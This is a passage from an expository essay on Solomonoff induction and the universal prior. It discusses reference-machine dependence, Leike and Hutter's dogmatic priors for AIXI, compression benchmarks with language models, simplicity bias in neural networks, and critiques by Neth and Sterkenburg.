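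It doesn't settle down. Müller constructs universal computers $M_1, M_2, M_3$ and so on, where $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and turns into $M_{i+1}$ otherwise. The chance of moving on rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, and the chance of continuing along the chain for ever is at least

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)\approx 0.289 .$$

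So the walk may leave $M_1$ and never return, and the long-run share of time it spends at each computer is zero. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, because each $M_i$ mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller's second proof shows that excluding the chain would not solve the problem. A renaming is a computable rule that rearranges all strings one-to-one, such as the swap of "green" and "blue" from the chosen day onward. If computer $C$ becomes $D$ after reading a certain bit, then the renamed $C$ becomes the renamed $D$ after the same bit. The walk therefore looks the same after everything is renamed, so its long-run shares would have to give each string the same probability as its renamed version. The records that A and B predict would then be equally probable. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, which would all need the same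 probability, and infinitely many equal positive numbers can't add up to one.

The walk does settle when it is restricted to certain sets of computers. In one of Müller's examples, every computer in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a certain password appears in the input. But a renamed version of the set works just as well, and the method gives no reason to prefer one set over another, so somebody still has to choose the machine and the password.

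Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for the same reason. Strings describe things only through some encoding, and encodings are arbitrary. A physicist who records the state of a gas may list the positions first or the velocities first, and the two records are renamings of each other. However, the proof covers only methods that treat all renamings alike. A method could penalize complicated renamings, so that reordering a list carried almost no penalty but swapping colours after a specific date carried a larger one. But measuring a renaming's complexity requires a language, and a speaker of the grue language can say that the green language is the renamed one.

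### Priors that converge and priors that run

If no language is privileged, the defence of the universal prior rests on agreement in the long run. Neth calls this the convergence reply, and he grants its mathematics. By the invariance theorem, two universal priors dominate each other, so neither gives probability zero to an event that the other considers possible. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then applies to the rescaled priors. As two such agents see more and more of the same data, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event goes to zero. (This holds except on a set of sequences that has probability zero under the priors, and some exceptions do exist.)

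A separate objection to the universal prior is that nobody can compute it. Its defenders respond with what Neth calls the approximation reply, which is that we can use a time-limited search for short programs and treat the universal prior as an ideal to approach.

Neth's dilemma is that the two replies don't work together. An approximation that people can use must be computable. He argues that it should also obey the ordinary rules of probability, since otherwise the agent would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Putnam's construction, which produced the contrary worlds of an earlier section, shows that any such prior $p$ gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can produce. A second approximation $p'$ may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the condition for the convergence theorem fails.

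Suppose $p'$ is the uniform prior, and $p$ gives half its weight to the uniform prior and half to the hypothesis that every bit is zero. If the data are all zeros, the probability that the zeros will continue for ever approaches one under $p$ but stays at zero under $p'$. Two agents with these priors therefore move towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if $p$ gives positive probability to some event that $p'$ rules out, then $p$ must give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

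The two approximations might come from applying the same search method to the green and grue languages, in which case the effect of the difference between the languages may never disappear. They might also come from applying two search methods to one language, so even if people agreed on a language, the choice of search method could still matter forever. If we admitted only approximations that rule out the same sequences, all of them would exclude certain computable patterns from the start, which is the kind of assumption that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

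Neth considers the objection that an agent might hold the universal prior as its real beliefs and use a computable approximation only to work out and report them, much as an engineer uses a rounded value of $\pi$. He doubts that any physical agent could hold such beliefs, since he finds it plausible that whatever such an agent represents and acts on must be computable.

The argument removes the guarantee that approximations will agree, but it doesn't show that real ones will disagree. Two approximations that each keep some weight on both A and B, and treat the readings alike, will still agree about the emeralds after enough informative readings. Agents who know each other's priors can also hedge by averaging them, as with the barcodes, although no computable average can cover every computable prior.

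### When the agent's choices decide what it sees

The beliefs of the agent with the grue language don't affect which emeralds it sees, so it eventually receives the evidence that corrects it. An agent that acts may never receive such evidence, because its beliefs affect its actions and its actions affect what it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines this problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI uses a universal prior over environments that respond to actions, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, where each reward is between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less.

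Suppose the agent faces two levers. The left one always pays 0.1 and the right one always pays 0.9. Start from an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ and construct an environment $\nu$ as follows. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, $\nu$ gives exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. After a single pull of the right lever, $\nu$ pays nothing, for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell. Now mix the two:

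$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is again a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment some weight. Let $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, so that the odds are about a million to one in favour of $\nu$, the same as between the emerald theories.

Each time the agent pulls the left lever and receives 0.1, $\nu$ and $\xi$ have given that result the same probability. The evidence between them is zero bits, and the odds stay where they were. If the agent considers the right lever, it expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so the value of that action is at most

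$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon ,$$

or less than one millionth. The left lever promises about 0.1. The agent therefore pulls left for ever, although a single payment from the right lever would refute $\nu$ completely. Its predictions are excellent throughout, since it learns exactly what the left lever pays. A test of its log loss would reveal nothing wrong.

Leike and Hutter prove this for any computable policy, not just "always pull left", and call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. The agent departs from the policy only if the reward it expects from following it falls below about $\varepsilon$, for instance because the left lever has stopped giving rewards. The result also applies to prediction when the agent is rewarded for its predictions. If it gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse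 than flipping a coin. This doesn't happen to an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the threat of a bad future doesn't affect it.

Their other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ actions. The reference machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of every program and uses them to scramble the actions. For example, a 1 in the fifth place swaps left and right on the fifth move. When the input is random, each action is as likely to have one effect as the other, and the agent can't use what it learns on one move to predict the scrambling on the next. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and that the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime is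 extended while the machine stays the same.

So there is no invariance theorem for the rewards that such agents obtain. Leike and Hutter apply this to a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and on a suitably chosen machine the policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

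One precaution is to accept only reference machines that have short interpreters to and from some ordinary machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run the ordinary one. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine in the lever example needs only 20 extra bits to run the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$. The policy "always pull left" is very short. They add that the precaution doesn't settle which machine should count as ordinary.

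Another remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring looks bad under its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent whose average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. At the levers, it would eventually pull the right one and discover its mistake. But if $\nu$ were the true environment, it would lose every later reward by pulling that lever, and it can't tell the two cases apart beforehand. BayesExp has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even satisfy its own criterion by falling into a trap, because every action there earns zero reward, so no action is better than any other.

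The problem does not arise in environments where no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and looks further ahead as time goes on. If the prior covers only this class, the agent's ordinary choices become as good as possible in the long run, without added exploration. The class does not include hell, so nobody can use hell to build a dogmatic prior.

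## Images, sound and text from the real world

Hells behind levers and languages built around "grue" show how a prior could go wrong. How often it would go wrong for an agent with a camera or a microphone depends on what cameras and microphones record. Measurements of such data bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Real data are compressible, meaning that some program shorter than the data prints them.
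- Short programs explain real data, either by printing them or by giving the probabilities of the process behind them.
- A general simplicity prior predicts real data as well as a prior tuned to their source.

A photograph that shrinks from 8 million bits to 4 million is compressible, but a 4-million-bit program is hardly a short explanation. A short explanation also doesn't guarantee good early predictions. The check rule for barcodes fits on one line, but an agent that had to learn it needed 121 codes before it benefited. A general prior can nearly match a tuned one even on incompressible data, as the universal prior does on fair coin flips.

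### Predicting the next pixel

A greyscale camera records each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An agent that considers all 256 values equally likely loses 8 bits on every pixel. In most photographs, however, neighbouring pixels have similar values, because they usually show the same patch of wall or sky. A row might read

100, 102, 101, 101, 104, 103, 180, 181,

with the edge of some object between the sixth pixel and the seventh.

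A second agent spreads 90 per cent of its belief evenly over the 15 values within 7 of the previous pixel, and the other 10 per cent evenly over the remaining 241 values. It loses $\log_2(15/0.9)=4.06$ bits on a pixel within 7 of the one before, and 11.23 bits on a pixel just past an edge. With 8 bits for the first pixel, it loses 43.6 bits on the whole row, compared with 64 under the uniform prior. The second agent loses fewer bits than the uniform prior on any picture where more than 45 per cent of pixels are within 7 of the one before. On pure static only 15 in 256 would be, and it would lose 10.8 bits per pixel, about a third more than the uniform prior.

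The resemblance between pixels extends beyond immediate neighbours. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad gradients that cross the whole frame to ripples a few pixels wide. In static, waves of every frequency have the same power on average, but in natural images the power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. A wave with twice as many cycles across the picture therefore has about a quarter of the power. This holds approximately for forests, streets and faces, although individual pictures vary. An engineer can use this pattern to predict a pixel from a whole neighbourhood instead of from one pixel. The pattern is only part of the structure, because shifting each wave by a random amount leaves its power unchanged but turns a street into something like a cloud, with no edges or objects.

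Rules of this kind are short. In the row above, the neighbour rule saves 2.9 bits on each pixel after the first. If the rule takes 300 bits to state, then by dominance the universal prior recovers those bits after about 100 pixels, which is less than one row of an ordinary photograph.

### A text model against PNG and FLAC

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) measured how much real data could be compressed using language models that are now several generations old. A language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the data into a file whose length is within a bit or two of the model's total log loss.

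They assembled a gigabyte each of text, photographs and speech, with random data as a control. The text was the start of a copy of English Wikipedia, and the speech came from audiobooks. The photographs were 488,821 greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the models. The first four compressors worked on each file as a whole, while the language models received 2,048 bytes at a time, with no memory of earlier pieces.

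| Compressor | Text | Photographs | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

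Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, yet it compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even better figures for it, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that some websites in its training data contained images or sound encoded as text. They attribute the result to the model adapting to its input. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, but its compression improves as it gets further into a sequence.

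The small network's prior is tuned to text, so it compresses Wikipedia better than any of the classical programs but more than doubles the size of photographs, much as the neighbour rule wastes bits on static. Enlarging such networks from 200,000 parameters to 3.2 million reduced compressed text from 30.9 to 17.0 per cent of its original size but increased compressed speech from 146.6 to 228.2 per cent.

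Decompressing Chinchilla's files requires the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed photographs and the model together come to 14,048 per cent of the original gigabyte. Chinchilla saves 10.5 percentage points over PNG, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of photographs before the savings matched its own size. Counting the parameters this way puts large networks at a heavy disadvantage. Sender and receiver could instead train identical networks while the data pass between them, so that only the training script would count, but Delétang and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for models of this size.

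None of this affects the first claim. Programs such as LZMA2 are tiny compared with a gigabyte, and they shrink all three kinds of real data substantially. Random data stay the same size, which follows from the counting argument for strings.

The same figures also bound the log loss of the universal prior, because a decompressor followed by a compressed file is a program that prints the original data. On the gigabyte of photographs, the universal prior's loss is at most 57.9 per cent of the raw size, which is LZMA2's figure, plus the length of the decompressor. Even if the decompressor and its translation into the reference machine's language took 100 kilobytes, they would add only 0.01 percentage points. For a single patch, however, 100 kilobytes is 49 times the size of the raw image, so the bound is useless. The bound derived from Chinchilla is useless even on the whole gigabyte if the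 shortest available description of the model is its 140 gigabytes of parameters.

The third claim therefore holds arithmetically for large amounts of data and tuned priors with short programs. LZMA2 compresses slightly better than both specialised formats in this test. The test may overstate LZMA2's advantage, since it laid out each patch as a single row of bytes, while PNG can normally use the pixel above as well as the one to the left. The photographs were also grey. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) argues that the obvious extension to colour, treating the red, green and blue parts of a picture as three separate grey pictures, has many limitations.

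### Looking for short programs

Chinchilla compresses a gigabyte of photographs to 48 per cent of its size, which is still 3.8 billion bits. A far shorter program might print the same photographs, because a compressor gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. Gzip would compress the floor of tiles laid by a pseudo-random generator no better than noise, although about 1,100 bits are enough to produce it. Compression tests therefore can't refute Schmidhuber's view that a short program computes everything we observe, and they haven't supported it either. They can support the weaker form of the second claim, in which a short program gives the probabilities and the data supply the rest, such as which objects stood in front of the camera and what noise its sensor added.

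Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, used a different test. They reasoned that if simple computations produce the world's data, short strings should occur in those data about as often as they do in the output of small random machines. They sampled 2,000 machines of each of three kinds: Turing machines with three states, cellular automata in which each cell depends on four cells of the previous row, and tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the back. They ran the machines and counted how often each string of a given length appeared in the output.

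For real data they used images from Wikimedia Commons reduced to black and white, 100 human genes, and 100 files from a hard drive. They ranked the strings by frequency in each source and compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Real source and length of strings | Turing machines | Cellular automata | Tag systems |
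|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive, 4 bits | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Genes, 4 bits | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Images, 4 bits | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Hard drive, 7 bits | 0.07 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Genes, 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Images, 7 bits | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

Zenil and Delahaye concluded that the physical world is statistically similar to the simulated one, because each real source correlated with at least one kind of machine. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) had already made a similar claim and cited it as support for the idea that nature computes.

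The numbers are weak evidence for this. At four bits there are only 16 strings, and the best agreement is 0.52. At seven bits, with 128 strings, there is almost no agreement. The machines' rankings also differ from one another. Even at four bits, the coefficient is 0.04 between Turing machines and tag systems and 0.02 between cellular automata and tag systems, so there is no single "algorithmic" ranking for real data to match. This is the reference machine problem again, and the strings are far too short for the invariance theorem to help. Some reported figures are also hard to accept. At five bits, the agreement between images and cellular automata appears as 0.60 in one place and 0.24 in another, although the coefficient must be the same in both directions.

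A tendency for each bit to repeat the previous one would explain much of what they found. On the hard drive, 0000 and 1111 each made up 9.3 per cent of the four-bit strings, and 0101 and 1010 were the least common. A coin that repeats its previous result 57 per cent of the time would produce 0000 and 1111 at the same rate, and would also produce 0101 and 1010 least often. Such a coin has a very short program, so the finding fits the weaker form of the second claim, but it gives no evidence of anything more elaborate than a tendency to repeat.

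Short strings may be a poor place to look for a simplicity bias in real-world data. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) tabulates the output of small Turing machines, in which 000 has a frequency of 0.0188 and 001 has a frequency of 0.0180. This difference of 0.06 bits of log loss would be easy to miss in real data even if it were there.

### Networks that favour simple functions

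Setting a neural network's parameters at random produces some functions more often than others, which gives the network a kind of prior. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured that prior on functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a table of 128 answers, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) possible functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by the compressed length of its table, using a Lempel-Ziv method from the same family as gzip. Simple functions appeared far more often, with a probability that fell roughly exponentially as complexity grew.

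They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the other 64. Any such training set is consistent with $2^{64}$ functions, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did well when the target function was simple and badly when it was very complex.

To check that the preference for simplicity caused this success, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The altered networks did much worse on simple targets, even though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This happened because there are many more complex functions than simple ones, with about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity starts out about equally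 likely. If it falls more slowly, complex functions are more probable in total, even when any one simple function is far more probable than any one complex function.

The experiment with seven-bit functions shows that a preference for simplicity helps on simple targets. The success of neural networks on real tasks, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs, makes it plausible that these tasks are simple in the same sense, but the experiment doesn't test this.

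Goldblum and colleagues made a related argument about language models in a paper on the no-free-lunch theorem and Kolmogorov complexity. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) credits them with demonstrating that even language models with random parameters favour low complexity. If real data also tend to have low complexity, the theorem's average over all possible worlds has little bearing on how these models perform on real data.

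What counts as simple still depends on the design of the network, somewhat as it depends on the choice of reference machine. Mészáros and colleagues trained several kinds of network on artificial languages, one of which contained strings that start with b and have an even number of a's. A program that checks whether a count is even is short in almost any programming language. Yet Transformers, the networks behind most language models, followed this rule in only 39 per cent of their completions on average, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, though results varied widely between runs. LSTMs, an older design, followed it in 93 per cent. Transformers did best on languages of matched and nested symbols, which linguists class as more complex.

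Sterkenburg objects to Mingard and colleagues' suggestion that Solomonoff induction might help to explain why networks generalise. He argues that every predictor corresponds to some code and so favours whatever is short in that code. For any predictor that a computer can run, he adds, one can construct a universal machine, with limits on time and program length, that makes the predictor count as an approximation of the universal prior. Calling a network such an approximation therefore doesn't explain its success. That seems right, but Mingard and colleagues' measurement is still informative. They used a measure from ordinary file compression, which nobody had built to fit the network, so the network's bias might not have matched it. They identified a particular bias, and the remaining question is which data it suits.

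### Training on the output of random programs

Nobody can run the universal prior on a photograph, but one can train a network on samples from something close to it. To generate each sample, one feeds random instructions to a universal machine, stops it after a fixed time, and records what it prints. The network is then trained to predict this output symbol by symbol, with as little log loss as possible. The mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often they come up, has the lowest possible average loss, so a perfectly trained network would make the same predictions as that mixture without further changes to its parameters.

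Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to do this with a universal machine. Their programming language had seven instructions, and they allowed each program 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. Larger networks predicted the output better. Some of what they had learned also carried over to other artificial data, including fifteen tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, where accuracy rose slightly. The tests included no photographs, speech or ordinary text.

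Training used 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences, which is enough for a particular 26-bit program to turn up about once. A random program could in principle draw a cow or print the works of Shakespeare, as Grau-Moya and colleagues remark, but such programs are extremely unlikely to appear in any sample. They acknowledge that their machines, unlike books and websites, need not give a high probability to the tasks people care about.

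Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested the idea on real data, including text and computer code. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, which removes some of the randomness and leaves patterns that a second network can learn. Without any training on real examples, the second network beat the uniform prior's 8 bits per character on all six test sets, and larger versions did better. The network also beat a tuned Markov model on some of the sets, but not all. The Markov model predicts each character from at most five before it and learns the frequencies as it reads. Because this method is simple and has a short program, an ideal universal prior should fall behind it by only a small number of bits.

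In the latest work in this area, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues train two networks together from random parameters. One writes programs for a universal machine, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The first network is rewarded when its programs would push the second network's parameters along the path of its recent learning. An earlier version rewarded programs whose output was hard to predict, which a program can achieve by printing random bytes. The newer reward gives little for noise or for output the second network has already learned to predict.

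Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, none of which had served as training data. Its loss fell steadily as they spent more computation $C$ on training, and they fitted the curve

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the level at which the loss would eventually settle. The exponents $\alpha$ were similar across most kinds of data, with DNA as the exception, and comparable to those of networks trained directly on natural data.

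This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something about pictures and speech from computation in general, without real-world examples. It doesn't establish the third claim, because two loss curves can have comparable exponents even if one is much higher at every scale. Real data also influenced the training slightly, since Cowsik and colleagues used the average loss on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

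Their comparison with fixed sources of training data is more informative. The learner improved much more slowly when the programs came from an unchanging prior that favours short ones, so a general source of programs was not enough. When the data came from random grammars, which suit language, the learner did well on text and similar material but less consistently on the rest, as is usual with a tuned prior.

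The slow improvement does not count against the universal prior itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that drawing programs from almost any computable distribution that gives every program some chance still yields a universal prior, only on a different reference machine. In the idealised case, then, the program-writing network changes only the reference machine. This adds at most a fixed number of bits to description lengths, but for a network that learns from a finite sample of programs, making up that difference can take most of its training.

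### What a small average error can hide

A trained network only approximates the mixture it was meant to learn, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated in October how much this matters. Let $w$ be the weight that the mixture gives to some source, and let $\eta$ be the network's average extra log loss over the whole stream, in bits, when the data come from the mixture. The exact mixture's total squared error on that source is at most of the order of $\log_2(1/w)$. For the network, the limit rises to the order of

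$$\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}.$$

Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a source always produces the same sequence, and the mixture gives its opening symbols a probability of only $2^{-30}$. A network could agree with the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives the next million or so bits even odds. The extra loss is at most a million bits, but it arises only once in $2^{30}$ streams, so the average is about 0.001 bits. Tests on samples from the network's own training distribution would probably miss this. On this source, the exact mixture's squared errors add up to about 21 at most, while the network's exceed 500,000.

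The extra error, averaged over all sources by weight, is only of order $\eta$. This fits the experiments, where networks trained on random programs do well on further random programs and less reliably on other data. A machine that executes random instructions rarely outputs a photograph. If the mixture gives photographs a tiny weight, good average performance in training is very little evidence that a network will do well on them.

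Li and Teng also show that, in the cases in between, the average error is at most of the order of $\log C+C\eta$ if no source is more than $C$ times as probable in use as it was in training. They give this as a reason to add training data from important but rare kinds of source, which amounts to tuning the prior. In the example, if the probability of the opening were raised from $2^{-30}$ to $2^{-10}$, the same average loss of 0.001 bits would allow only one blind guess instead of a million.

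## Whether an agent should start from the universal prior

Adding photographs to a network's training data helps because someone knows the network will be given photographs. An agent that knows nothing about the data it will receive can't tune its prior this way, and the case for the universal prior concerns such an agent.

Many Bayesians think that no prior is the right one for an agent to start from. On their view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rationality requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent and to change by Bayes' rule. The prior is an assumption that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. Rathmanner and Hutter disagree because of the dominance bound.

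### The argument from least loss

An agent that doesn't know its source can't tell which prior will lose the fewest bits, but it can choose one that never loses more than a fixed number of bits beyond what any computable prior loses. The uniform prior fails this test on a run of ones, and Laplace's rule fails it on the alternating string. The universal prior passes, which gives such an agent a reason to use it.

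The argument resembles one that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made about induction. He granted that nobody can prove induction will work, but argued that it will succeed if success is possible. If the frequency of an outcome converges in the long run, someone who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually find the limit. Sterkenburg thinks that Reichenbach's version was unconvincing and that one based on the universal prior might do better. The newer version assumes that people's methods of prediction are computable, but not that nature is.

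The guarantee's usefulness depends on the size of the constant $K(m)$. The uniform prior has a loss of exactly $n$ bits on $n$ bits of data, so the bound for a source $m$ guarantees an improvement only once knowing $m$ would have saved more than $K(m)$ bits. With the shop's stock list, the bound alone guarantees no advantage over the check rule until about the 32,000th scan, although an agent that learns the list product by product is ahead after about 220. The bound is often pessimistic, but an agent that relies on it alone can't assume its results will beat the bound.

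Other mixtures have the same kind of guarantee. An engineer who has 1,024 candidate predictors can give each a weight of 1/1,024, and the mixture will never lose more than 10 bits to the best of them on any data. In general, a mixture loses at most $-\log_2 w$ bits to a predictor of weight $w$. The engineer's mixture runs on an ordinary computer, but the universal prior has the advantage of including every computable predictor.

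But then the universal prior is missing from its own list, because it isn't computable. Levin got round this by widening the list to every assignment of probabilities that a program can approximate from below. The wider list does contain members that dominate all the others, and the universal prior is one of them. Sterkenburg points out that this holds for the probabilities of whole strings but fails for the predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. Another program could then print 1s until the approximated probability of a further 1 passed one half, print a 0, and repeat these steps forever. The sequence is computable, so the predictions should converge on it, yet each 0 comes just when the agent considers a 1 more likely. If predictors are allowed to consult a halting oracle, the same problem arises for sequences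 that are computable with that oracle.

So the universal prior is the best of a class of methods that nobody can use. Sterkenburg adds that if we accept an uncomputable predictor, a plain mixture of all computable priors would be just as reliable on computable sources. Its probabilities would also sum to one, while those of the universal prior do so only after rescaling.

Defenders can reply that ideals are useful even when nobody can reach them. Sterkenburg considers this reply and finds that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He asks, "Did we need all this math for that?" The question is a little unfair, because the mathematics also shows how much loss can result from leaving a hypothesis out (unlimited) and from including it (at most $-\log_2 w$ bits). It is a fair criticism of the theory as a practical guide, though,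 since the theory doesn't tell an engineer which of two computable approximations is better.

Dai gave a more modest defence in a comment on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014). He thought the original motivation for the universal prior was that it is not too different from the right prior, whatever that is, rather than that it is the right prior itself. Provided the right prior is computable, the two give much the same predictions after enough observations. This seems to me the best statement of what dominance supports. Dominance gives us reason to expect the universal prior to be a tolerable substitute for a better prior, but does not settle whether a better one exists.

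### Whether data make the prior unimportant

The commenter who raised the problem of wired-in priors in simulated worlds thought that an agent's starting prior hardly matters, because the agent soon collects enough data to outweigh any prior that isn't dogmatic. A dogmatic prior is one that assigns some probabilities of zero or one.

This is correct within a fixed list of hypotheses. If one agent starts with odds of a thousand to one against the barcode check rule and another starts with odds of a million to one, they differ by about 10 bits. The second agent needs only three more valid barcodes to catch up.

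However, avoiding probabilities of zero and one is not enough. The uniform prior gives every finite string a positive probability, but an agent that uses it never learns anything. The table compares five agents about to watch a coin being flipped. They all start by giving heads a probability of one half and follow Bayes' rule exactly.

| What the agent believes about the coin | First flip is heads | Next flip is heads, after ten heads |
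|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its bias was unknown, but it landed heads in 500 of 1,000 earlier flips | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Its bias is unknown | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| A magician has made both sides the same | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whichever side has come up less often is due | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The last agent reverses Laplace's rule. After $n$ flips with $n_1$ heads, it gives heads the probability $(n-n_1+1)/(n+2)$. Such priors are called anti-inductive. On a run of twenty heads, this prior loses 65 bits, compared with 20 for the uniform prior and 4.4 for Laplace's. On a run of a thousand heads, it loses about 8,540 bits, compared with 1,000 and 10. The agent never uses a probability of zero or one, but more data only make its predictions worse. It also won't conclude from its record that something has gone wrong, because every failure makes it more confident that the next flip will be tails.

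Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Benya's essay, suggested that evolution has killed off creatures with anti-inductive priors. He added that he chose this explanation by relying on his own mind's preference for simple ones. His suggestion explains why we don't meet many such creatures, but it couldn't persuade a creature that had anti-inductive priors.

The condition under which data do override the prior comes from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which Neth applies to pairs of universal priors. Let $\mu$ be the true source and $\xi$ the agent's prior. The agent's predictions approach the true probabilities, except in cases that have probability zero under $\mu$, if

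$$\mu(A)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \xi(A)>0\qquad\text{for every event }A .$$

An "event" can be a claim about the whole future, such as "every flip lands heads", as well as a finite string. If the coin has two heads, this event has true probability one, but the uniform prior gives it probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent does fail.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Laplace's prior also gives an unending run of heads probability zero, since its probability for $n$ heads in a row is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. As the run continues, its probability that the next flip will be heads still approaches one. But however many heads it has seen, an agent with this prior remains certain that tails will eventually turn up, so its beliefs about the distant future never become correct.

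Any mixture that gives the true source some weight, however little, meets the condition. The claim that almost any prior will do is therefore right about a very large class of priors, though all of them already treat the true source as possible. The universal prior gives weight to every computable source, which by Putnam's argument no computable prior can do.

The same commenter distinguished an agent that starts with a simplicity prior from one that always applies a fixed preference for simplicity to its sensory data. The first learns that barcodes are never one digit long and adjusts its expectations, while the second keeps expecting short ones.

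For a Bayesian agent, most of this distinction disappears. Bayes' rule has no learning-rate parameter, and the agent's prior determines what it will conclude from any possible stream of data. The first agent adjusts to barcodes because its prior already contained programs for twelve-digit codes, and each valid code moves weight towards them. Its preference for short programs also persists. Two deterministic programs that have fitted all the data so far keep their original relative weights, so a century of green emeralds leaves the odds against grue unchanged.

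The remaining distinction is between an agent that carries its beliefs from one problem to the next and an agent that starts again each time. If an agent returns to the toy machine's prior before every scan, it loses 49 bits on a typical barcode. After ten thousand scans it has lost 490,000 bits, compared with 398,600 for the uniform prior. This agent does apply a simplicity prior directly to each new piece of sensory data, and it predicts badly even in an ordinary supermarket, without any strange simulation. Hutter's advice to carry the posterior forward already rules out such an agent.

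### What simplicity contributes

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, disputes a common argument that Solomonoff's convergence theorem justifies Occam's razor. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour short programs and the theorem shows that they are reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg argues that the case for their reliability does not depend on simplicity.

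He relies on a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. It strengthens the agreement between two ways of constructing a prior, feeding coin flips to a universal machine and taking a weighted average of all the sources that a program can approximate from below. The weights need not follow program length, as long as a program can approximate them too. Taken over all universal machines and all such weights, the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors.

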